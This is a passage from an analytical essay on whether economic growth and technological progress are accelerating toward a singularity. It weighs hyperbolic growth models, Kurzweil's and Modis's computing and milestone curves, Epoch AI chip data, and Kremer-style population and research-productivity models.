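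Christiano regards Britain's lead of a few centuries over China as ordinary bad luck. From the vantage point of 1000 CE, a model like Roodman's could probably have placed the Industrial Revolution 500 to 1,000 years earlier or later. This uncertainty protects the growth law from the objection, but it also makes the law little help in predicting events on a scale of centuries, which is how people now want to use it.

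Christiano's best evidence comes from the centuries after 1500, where the figures are more reliable. In Roodman's data, output grew by about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1700, then 0.5% until 1820, 0.8% until 1870 and 2.1% until 1913. Growth kept rising for two centuries, which doesn't look like a switch from one constant rate to another. Christiano also argues that these centuries deserve more weight than their length suggests, because under the growth law a period's weight depends on how many times the economy doubled in it. In Roodman's series, output doubled five times between 1 million BCE and 10,000 BCE, about seven times between then and 1500, and eight times since. Measured in doublings, the disputed period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 is therefore only about a third of the record.

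Garfinkel never claimed that the change was instantaneous. Industry spread from country to country over a long time, so there is no reason to expect world growth to change abruptly. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population across Europe and Asia after 1500, which could happen only once. China shows how misleading this population growth can be. Its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, yet by one estimate its income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at that time differed by up to 15%. The data after 1500 rule out an abrupt switch, but they can't distinguish a long acceleration from a transition that took three hundred years, because growth would rise throughout the period in either case.

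Christiano also proposed a simpler test of the earlier period, comparing growth over very long stretches. On Roodman's figures, population grew 3.6-fold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate it would have grown more than 1,800-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but it grew only 42-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point. Nearly all of the difference comes from before 5000 BCE. In the five thousand years before 1 CE, population grew 34-fold, close to the 43-fold growth that the same rate would have produced. The test is therefore good evidence that farming raised the growth rate, but it gives hardly any sign of an acceleration between the spread of farming and 1700.

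Christiano also found the radiocarbon graphs unconvincing. The bursts of growth come at different dates in different regions, and an accelerating process with a lot of random variation would produce similar bursts anyway. People who change how they live also leave different amounts of debris, so a jump in deposits may not reflect a jump in population. Garfinkel conceded that archaeologists might have dated the start of "intensive" farming by when growth took off, in which case the link between the two would prove nothing.

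### Roodman on the exponent and the errors

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer thought, although any B above zero leads to a singularity. Evidence that B is not 1 therefore shows only that Kremer's speed was wrong. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question and that the review had mixed the two questions. Garfinkel said that, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, a long acceleration would require an estimate of B that was not significantly below 0.5. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the years before 1700 includes zero and ends just below the 0.56 that Roodman found for population over the full record. Even taken at face value, these figures can't settle whether B is above zero.

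Roodman's other objection was that neither side had defined a good fit. If population is modeled as a curve plus an error, with no rules about the errors, then any curve will fit, because the errors can make up any difference between the curve and the data. Roodman's example is the outline of the Manhattan skyline. The usual rule is that each error should be independent of the others. If a curve is too low for ten dates in a row, its errors are connected and its shape is probably wrong. Kremer had checked for this, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's results too quickly. Hanson's fits of separate growth modes did not include this check, nor did most of the claims in the discussion.

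Roodman's own model does specify how its errors should behave, but the actual errors don't fit. Errors at neighbouring dates are correlated, as in the backtest, and Roodman found that if the model were right, a correlation that strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. Roodman concluded that, within this model, the agricultural and industrial revolutions could not be random variation around a smooth acceleration.

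Roodman, who built the best case for a smooth law, wrote that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic" and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. A model of separate jumps may still be wrong, since nobody has put one through the same test. Roodman also knew of no simple theory that would produce jumps. Hanson's equation, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate.

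### What follows if growth came in jumps

A model without a smooth curve can still forecast a singularity. Hanson, whose model consists entirely of jumps, predicted another jump within about a century, after which the economy would double in weeks. Roodman points out that if Hanson had continued the pattern, the jump after that would come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds, and the series would end in a singularity.

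*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes a milder version of this argument. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years, very slow by the standard of Hanson's forecast, and lasted for twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years. By then output would have grown a million-fold and would presumably be close to some physical limit. Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason for jumps to follow a regular pattern, and that the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker if it depended on such jumps.

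Garfinkel accepts part of this as well. If the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, a forecaster who knew nothing else might reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. But that estimate doesn't cover timing, which depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. There have been two jumps in about twelve thousand years, or one every six thousand, and at that rate the chance of another in the next century is under 2%. Output doubled between fifteen and sixteen times over the same period, or roughly eight times per jump. A century of growth at 3% contains more than four doublings, which puts the chance at about 43%. Christiano counts in doublings because more changes each year in a larger, faster-growing economy. That is plausible if growth itself causes the jumps, but calendar years are the better measure if the jumps come from rare accidents of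 geography or politics. Two jumps are far too few to show which measure is right.

Both calculations also assume that the Industrial Revolution belongs to a series. It may instead have been a single transition, in which some obstacle to growth disappeared. An obstacle can disappear only once, so such a transition would give no reason to expect another, and growth might continue at the modern rate or slow down. One commenter on Garfinkel's review suggested that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions and that people have found most of them in the past two hundred years. In that case, the whole episode would be an S-curve and growth would return towards zero.

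The economic historian Anton Howes, who studies the causes of the Industrial Revolution, offered a way to connect the two pictures. Each invention raises output by a limited amount. The first farmers to replace the plough with a tractor gain the most, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Long-run growth is a series of such gains, and it speeds up when they arrive closer together. Each gain also affects total output only in proportion to the size of its industry. A large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed world output, because nearly everyone farmed. The pace of invention could therefore have been rising for centuries before 1800 without showing up in estimates of total output or population, even perfectly accurate ones.

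## Extending curves of technological progress

Most figures for world output before 1800 are guesses, but good records of the price and speed of calculating machines go back to the 1890s. Computing is also more closely tied to a technological singularity than output is, since any machines that take over invention will run on it. Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast based on computing.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

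In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Engineers, for example, use computers to design faster computers. Kurzweil applies the law to living things and all technology, but his best measurements are of computing.

Kurzweil compared 49 twentieth-century machines by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and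 three-dimensional circuits to take over after that.

A simple model accounts for the acceleration. Computing power per dollar, V, depends on how much people know about building computers. That knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing they do, which is V multiplied by spending. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth, and fits it to the data with the formula

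V = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and about 11 months in 2025. V stays finite at every date, so Kurzweil's singularity is a period in which progress only looks vertical to unaided humans.

Kurzweil makes the much stronger claim that the rate of progress of technology as a whole doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The computing data show a much slower acceleration, with the growth rate in the formula above taking 57 years to double. Kurzweil's claim depends instead on the dates of great turning points in history.

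### Lists of milestones

The first cells took billions of years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web spread in less than ten. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis studied this pattern more rigorously by collecting 302 dates from 13 lists of major events. His sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and a Nobel-winning biochemist. He merged the dates into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

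*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits hyperbolas to Modis's milestones and to a similar list. On the curve for Modis's list, the number of milestones per year is about 2.05 ÷ (2029 − year). This rate reaches one a year by December 2026, with each milestone supposedly as important as the invention of writing. The curve for the other list reaches infinity in 2027.

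The entries on such lists would probably cluster near the present even if history had not accelerated, because people know more about recent centuries, care more about them and divide them more finely. If each gap between entries is half as long as the one before, all the future gaps add up to the length of the latest one. Extrapolating the list will therefore predict a singularity soon after its final entry, whether it was written in 1500 or 2000.

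Modis's own data has this problem. Sagan's list scales the history of the universe down to one calendar year, going month by month at first and second by second at the end. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be choosing events to fill each slot, and shorter slots near the end make the events crowd together. Modis then sorted all 302 dates into periods that also get shorter towards the present, sized so that each would contain one cluster. Only Sagan and Modis covered the twentieth century, so the steepest part of the curve depends largely on which events Modis thought were important.

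The dates can also change a great deal between versions. The list printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) puts the taming of fire at 325,000 years ago and the invention of agriculture at 19,200 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) puts them at 700,000 and about 10,000 years ago.

Patents avoid some of this bias because the patent office counts them as they arrive. Bellina and colleagues found that US patents have grown only exponentially, and more slowly since about 1860 than before. The number of technology codes the office uses grew linearly until 1980. Patent counts are a poor measure of an invention's importance, but they show no sign of growing toward infinity at a finite date.

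### Modis's S-curve

Modis accepts that milestones have crowded together but thinks the crowding is about to end. Growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off at a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve:

x = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, α is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when x reaches half of M and is increasing by the most per year. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference and x grows exponentially. When x has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, it equals (1 − p) times the exponential it initially followed. At 1% of the ceiling, it is therefore only 1% below the exponential.

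In this example, three quantities start at 1 and initially double every year:

| Year | Exponential, no ceiling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

For the first five years the three curves agree to within about 3%, a smaller difference than most historical measurements could detect. By year 20 the largest value is about a thousand times the smallest. Someone with only the first five years of data could not tell which curve was right.

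In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis tries to estimate how much growth remains in any trend that is starting to look explosive. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a gap Modis thinks people would notice. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below 13%. Modis also says that a process below 10% of its ceiling can't have much effect on society. Together, these limits leave room for only another seven- to tenfold increase.

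The upper limit follows from the mathematics if the data are accurate enough. The lower limit is supported by little more than a comparison with tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat. A technology at 0.1% of its ceiling could already be important and still grow a thousandfold. Ceilings are also easy to announce too early. In 2012 Modis wrote that the number of Internet users had stopped growing, at least for the time being, but it has since more than doubled.

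Modis's other argument is based on the milestones. Modis defines the complexity a milestone adds as one divided by the time until the next, and fits the slope of a logistic curve to that quantity, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. Modis's 2002 paper reports a "confidence level" of 70% for the logistic and 30% for an exponential. These are the probabilities that chance alone would produce a fit at least that bad if the curve were right, not the probabilities that each curve is right. The test rejected neither curve. The logistic fit better, but the fit depends heavily on the last few milestones, for which Modis had no other dates to compare and had to assign the error margins arbitrarily.

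In the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the last, so infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2020. In an update twenty years after the original paper, Modis points out that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared. The logistic fit put the next one around 2033. This counts against the exponential, although Modis again decided what qualified as a milestone, and someone else might have accepted the smartphone for 2008.

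The logistic forecast has also changed. Modis now lists artificial intelligence as a milestone dated 2023, ten years earlier than forecast, and expects the next cluster around 2050. He now places the peak in the rate of change in the early twenty-first century, whereas the 2002 paper put it at about 1990. The last five gaps on the 2026 list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. None is longer than the one before it, so the decline Modis predicts has yet to appear in the data. The predicted decline comes from the logistic formula, which is symmetrical, so the rate of change has to fall as steeply as it rose. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same milestones could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

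### Whether a chain of S-curves can keep growing

In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil says his own book had already made the point about S-curves. Each technology levels off, but another replaces it. If five technologies in a row each improve computing a thousandfold before they stall, the total improvement is a million billionfold, and the whole sequence can look like one slightly wavy line on a logarithmic graph. Kurzweil also objects that most of Modis's examples of growth levelling off, such as car accidents, AIDS cases and GDP, have nothing to do with information technology. Kurzweil estimates that the laws of physics allow computing to improve by another factor of trillions.

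Modis has two answers. The first is that slow periods separate successive S-curves, because a new technology needs time to get going. But there may be hardly any lull if engineers develop the next technology while the current one is still improving. The second is that the whole chain forms a larger S-curve, which must also level off. That has to be true eventually in a finite world, but the ceiling of a large S-curve is no easier to estimate from its early part than the ceiling of a small one.

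Vernor Vinge, commenting on the same chapter, said the critical question was how much computing power and software superhuman intelligence would require, and whether progress would get that far. If progress levels off above that point, computing can follow an S-curve and still bring about a technological singularity. Kurzweil tried to answer the question about computing power by estimating that a human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023.

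### Where the computing trend stands

The research group Epoch AI found that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). Kurzweil's formula requires a doubling in about 11 months. Computing is still getting cheaper at an exponential rate, but the acceleration that Kurzweil found in the twentieth century has not continued in these chips.

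The level of computing power per dollar is also well short of the forecast. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 175 trillion simple (8-bit) operations per second, around 1% of Kurzweil's figure for a brain. The most cost-effective chip in Epoch AI's data, made for Google, reached about 2%. The comparison is rough because an operation on a chip may not match one of Kurzweil's "calculations". Kurzweil thought a hundredfold error would shift the dates by only about six years, but at 49% a year, a hundredfold improvement takes nearly twelve years.

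Epoch AI's figures show lulls of the kind Modis described. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Over a longer period the lulls average out. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. Spending on AI chips has soared, but so far the long-run rate of improvement has hardly changed. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's model, in which higher spending should make the technology improve faster.

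The total amount of computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar:

| Quantity measured by Epoch AI | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 2023–25 | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power added each quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power added each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
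| Total AI computing power | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

The slowdown since 2023 is large, but 2023 was an unusual year because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush for computing power and Nvidia had a new chip, the H100. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect another gap between generations of chips. The growth rate also depends on what is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold.

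Most of the extra computing power came from spending more money. In Epoch AI's data, purchases of AI chips rose from about $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a fivefold increase. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.3 over the same two years. Spending cannot grow like this for long. It rose by 63% in 2025, and at that rate it would exceed world output, now over $100 trillion a year, in about 14 years. Before then, growth in computing power would have to slow towards the rate that cheaper chips and a growing economy could support, even if electricity supply did not limit it sooner.

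### From cheap computing to economic growth

In 2001 Kurzweil also forecast that the US economy could grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil later argued that GDP misses most of the value of digital products. A smartphone is far more powerful than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, and many online services are free. If he is right, GDP understates how well off people are, but a forecast of computing power is then not a forecast of measured output.

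The Australian economist John Quiggin has a different explanation, which depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it rises a thousandfold in twenty. In *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin (2005) describes two possible outcomes. Computers might do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they did in photography and music, and each industry would then improve at the pace of computing.

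Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of one, the extra purchases offset the lower price and total spending stays the same. If the price of computing falls to a thousandth of its original level, spending on it falls to a quarter at an elasticity of 0.8, quadruples at 1.2, and grows about 32-fold at 1.5. Economists measure an industry's weight in the economy by what people spend on it, so a thousandfold increase in computing power can leave computing's share unchanged or reduce it.

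How much computing adds to overall growth depends on its share of the economy. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and becomes 40% more productive each year adds about two percentage points to annual growth. If its share and rate of improvement stay constant, so does its contribution, and overall growth does not accelerate. Exponential progress in computing can therefore produce accelerating growth only if computing's share rises.

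Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because growth can continue at around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one. It may be close to one if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power. People would then keep buying more computing as it got cheaper, but it wouldn't take over the economy. In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one. Information technology's share of investment had grown, but the part of the economy it drove was still small.

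In November 2026 Quiggin republished the essay with a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, which says that the IT share of the economy has been broadly constant for decades. Quiggin then applies the same question to AI. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. In that case, investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. Quiggin finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but says nobody can tell for sure.

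The recent chip purchases don't show that demand is elastic, even though spending rose fivefold while each dollar bought more than twice as much computing. New AI models gave buyers reasons to want more chips at any given price, and many of the purchases were made in the hope of revenue that has yet to arrive. A better test would be whether the customers who pay to use AI keep increasing their total spending as its price falls.

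## Population, ideas and the end of the acceleration

A curve fitted to past growth doesn't explain why growth accelerated, and without knowing why, nobody can tell how long the acceleration will last. The usual explanation is a feedback loop between population and ideas. More people produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a poor world higher output supports more people. The last step stopped holding when people in richer countries began to have smaller families.

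### Why more people could mean faster growth

The loop depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Two farmers can't use the same plough in different fields at the same time, but if one of them works out a better design, every farmer in the world can eventually copy it. Inventing it takes the same work whether ten people benefit or ten million. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

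Kremer expressed the loop in three equations. If A is the level of technology, N is the number of people and the amount of land is fixed, then

output = A·N^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Income per person is A·N^(α−1), so it falls as population rises unless technology improves.

The next equation comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Kremer's simplest version assumes that population adjusts at once, so income always stays at the same level, m. Solving for N gives

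N = (A ÷ m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, the outer exponent is 3. A 10% improvement in technology could make everyone 10% richer, but instead it supports 33% more people at the old income. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology.

Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so

growth rate of A = k·N

where k is research productivity per person. Putting the three together gives

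growth rate of N = k·N ÷ (1 − α)

This is the growth law with B = 1. Twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, which lets population grow twice as fast. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would have grown only exponentially.

Britain industrialised before China, although China had far more people. Kremer reconciles this with the equations by arguing that ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example, is rich because its people can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. Institutions and income can explain why some countries invent more than others at a given time, while the world's total population explains why invention speeds up over thousands of years.

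Regions with no contact provide a better test, because they could not borrow technology from each other. Open Philanthropy describes Kremer's comparison of five such regions, in which the ranking by technology in 1500 matches the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. The test does not rely on disputed ancient growth rates, but it has only five cases, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

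### How the loop broke

Population can't adjust immediately when technology improves. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, points out that women can have only so many children, however much food there is. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises above subsistence and keeps rising.

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population stops accelerating because its growth rate rises with income in poor societies but falls with income in rich ones. Kremer cites several possible reasons for the fall, including higher wages, which mean parents give up more income when they spend time raising children, and parents' choice to educate each child for longer. In the model, population growth therefore rises for millennia and then declines because people have become rich, without any famine or environmental collapse.

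The demographic transition is the shift to small families as countries grow richer. It began in the developed countries around 1880, but the growth rate of the world's population kept rising until the 1960s. By 2020 the rate had fallen below 1% a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts births per woman at 2.24, less than half the figure for 1950.

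The eighty-year gap between 1880 and the 1960s matters because most new technology comes from a few rich countries, where families shrank first. Income growth in those countries stopped speeding up around 1900. World output growth kept speeding up for another half-century or more, partly because poorer countries were adopting existing technology.

In Alexander's account, money bought food before the transition, the food supported more people, and some of them became researchers. Afterwards, money bought machines instead, and although a tractor can do the work of many farmhands, "tractors can't invent things". Richer countries can send more people to university, but only from the existing population.

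### Yakovenko's new fit

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) revisited the 1960 doomsday equation with data up to 2023. The data were HYDE estimates for the years before 1800, figures from the statistics organisation Gapminder for 1800 to 1949, and World Bank totals from 1960 on.

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population in this series grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then gradually sped up, following

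growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

The term 1/T is a constant growth rate, with T equal to 2,800 years. The term N/C is Kremer's law again, and it dominates once population is large enough. On this path, population would not become infinite until 3130, and the world would have only about 0.8 billion people today.

Around 1700, population began to follow a steeper curve, described by the same formula with different constants. C fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, and the predicted date of infinite population became earlier, at 2030. For the population of the time, about 580 million, the old constants give growth of 0.09% a year and the new ones 0.39%. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

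This supports von Foerster's formula for the past three centuries but not for all of history. A single law with fixed constants can't produce a fourfold jump, so Yakovenko's result is closer to Garfinkel's view that growth changed once, around the Industrial Revolution. But the jump may be less abrupt than it appears from the two curves, since in Kremer's table population was already growing by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century.

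Yakovenko dates the departure from the hyperbola to about 2000. That date partly reflects the choice of graph, which plots one divided by population and so makes even big differences look small when population is large. The fitted hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people in 2000, about 40% more than there were, and it was already 17% too high in 1960. As with the 1960 formula, the actual growth rate had fallen below the curve's growth rate decades earlier.

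To replace the infinity with a peak, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics:

N = 263 billion ÷ √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is close to a hyperbola. Near 2030, it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion and then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. Over those 32 years, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year.

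UN projections already count against Yakovenko's forecast. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses them, gives 8.30 billion people in July 2026. This exceeds Yakovenko's maximum, but the excess is weak evidence by itself because the World Bank's totals are slightly lower than the UN's. The growth rate is better evidence, because the projected 0.83% for 2026 is about twice what the formula allows and would have to fall to zero within four years for the forecast to hold. Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would not change the main findings, but such a delay would separate the population peak from the date of the singularity, and the formula requires the two to coincide.

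Yakovenko also suggests that growth stopped accelerating because people can't live and reproduce any faster. On a hyperbola, the time population needs to grow substantially keeps shrinking, and by the late twentieth century it had fallen to about the length of a human life. But a limit on how fast people reproduce would hold the growth rate at its maximum, whereas the rate has fallen by more than half. Kremer's explanation, that people chose smaller families, accounts for the fall as well as the end of the rise.

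### When population will peak

In the UN's latest full projections (UN 2024), world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The peak is earlier and lower than the UN expected ten years before, mainly because births fell faster than expected in some of the largest countries, especially China. In more than half of all countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number that keeps a population stable in the long run without migration.

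The peak may come much sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They argue that the world needs about 2.2 births per woman to replace itself, because more children die young in poor countries. They think the fertility rate has probably fallen below that level already. In recent data, 37 countries had 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

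Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's work also complicates the claim that people have fewer children because they are richer. Births are now falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer women. They considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and the move to cities, and found that none explains the pattern. This weakens Kremer's account of why births fell, but not the claim that the loop has broken. If extra output no longer leads to extra people in poor countries either, the break is more complete than Kremer's model implies.

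There is also little sign that the link will return. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. Government incentives can raise births in a given year without much effect on the lifetime number, since some parents just have children earlier.

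### Ideas are getting harder to find

Fewer births would matter less for growth if each researcher were becoming more productive, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity has fallen. They defined it as the growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

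"Harder to find" refers here to percentage improvements. A researcher who adds as much computing power as a predecessor did, in absolute terms, adds a smaller percentage to a larger total and so counts as less productive. The economist Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had already built this into a growth model in the 1990s. In Kremer's version of it,

yearly increase in A = k·N·A^φ

where N can stand for the number of researchers. With φ = 1, each researcher raises technology by a fixed percentage, as in Kremer's simple model. With φ = 0, each adds a fixed amount. Suppose technology stands at 50 and the research workforce adds 1 a year, which is growth of 2%. When technology reaches 100, the same workforce still adds 1, but that is now only 1%. To keep growth at 2%, the number of researchers has to double each time technology doubles. For any φ below 1, steady growth requires a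 growing research workforce.

Jones's model fits the past eighty years well. Open Philanthropy notes that the number of researchers grew exponentially over that period, while income per person in the leading economies grew at only a constant rate. Under this model, a population that stops growing is a serious problem, but Gilson (2022) points out in *Baby Bust* that economists' models usually assume population will grow forever.

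To match both the long acceleration and the steady growth of modern times, Kremer set φ at 2/5 and assumed that research output rises slightly faster than the number of researchers. With those values, technology grows by 2% a year if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. The table starts from this case and varies the growth in researchers to give a rough estimate of the effect.

| Research workforce | Technology growth after 50 years | After 100 years | Technology after 100 years, compared with today | In the long run |
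|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4 times | steady growth |
| Stays constant | 1.3% | 0.9% | 3.7 times | ever slower growth |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.4 times | never above 3.2 times |

A constant research workforce can keep improving technology forever, but more and more slowly. If the workforce shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. Measurements by Bloom and colleagues suggest a steeper slowdown, because by their figures the workforce has to grow by about 5% a year, not 1%, to sustain growth of around 2%.

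Even without population growth, a country can increase its number of researchers for a while by moving people out of other jobs. The United States has done a lot of this, but the shift can't continue indefinitely. If researchers made up 1% of a constant workforce and their number doubled every 13 years, everyone would be a researcher after 86 years.

The growing difficulty of improving technology might also be the main reason the acceleration ended, with small families playing only a minor part. Open Philanthropy judged this unlikely, because in several growth models the acceleration would have continued if extra output had still produced extra people. In Kremer's equations, with α at 2/3, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, so growth keeps accelerating unless the doubling also makes the next percentage improvement at least eight times as hard. The figures from Bloom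 and colleagues imply that it becomes about six times as hard, which is uncomfortably close. But Kremer thinks that value of α gives land a generous role in production. If land's role is smaller, growth could keep accelerating even if improvements became far harder.

### Which stretch of history to extend

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. If that continues, Americans in 2100 will be a little over four times as rich as today. Extrapolating from world output since 10,000 BCE gives explosive growth instead. Open Philanthropy reports that Roodman's model puts the first year of 30% growth at 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Extrapolating the fall in birth rates gives a shrinking research workforce and slower growth.

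The choice of historical period can determine a growth forecast. In a survey of economists that Open Philanthropy cites, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey included growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but none for earlier years.

Neither the long record nor the recent one is clearly the right one to use. The recent figures are much better, but they cover a single period of steady growth. The long record includes large changes in the growth rate, which are what a forecaster of another change needs to study, but its early figures are the least reliable. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, would give more weight to recent growth when forecasting the next few years and more to the long record when forecasting further ahead. But Davidson also argues that a single theory can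 account for acceleration, steady growth and slowdown:

| Period | What extra output brings | Research workforce | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people | Grows ever faster | Accelerates |
| From about 1880 to now | Richer people, more of whom do research | Grows at a steady rate | Holds steady |
| As population levels off | Richer people, but no more of them | Grows slowly or shrinks | Slows down |

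If this theory is right, ten thousand years of acceleration are not evidence that growth will speed up now, because extra output no longer leads to more people. The steady growth since 1880 is equally weak evidence that growth can never speed up again, since that depends on whether something else, such as AI that can do research, has the same effect that extra people once had.

One weakness of the theory is that it implies a fairly smooth acceleration before 1880, whereas Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a break around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson thinks the loop and the break both mattered. Another weakness is that economists built these models knowing that births had fallen, and added a mechanism to make them fall, so the match with the past 140 years is less impressive than a successful prediction would have been.

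Steady growth is hard to explain in any theory. In most models it requires some quantity to have exactly the right value, and the slightest change sends growth towards zero or infinity. Jones's model requires the number of researchers to grow at a constant rate, which roughly happened in the twentieth century but is unlikely to continue in the twenty-first. The economist Pietro Peretto has proposed a model in which steady growth arises without such a coincidence, because new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. But it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that a ban on new firms would make output infinite. Davidson gives about a 75% probability to models like Jones's as the explanation for the recent period, and thinks the difficulty of explaining steady growth suggests that the period may be temporary.

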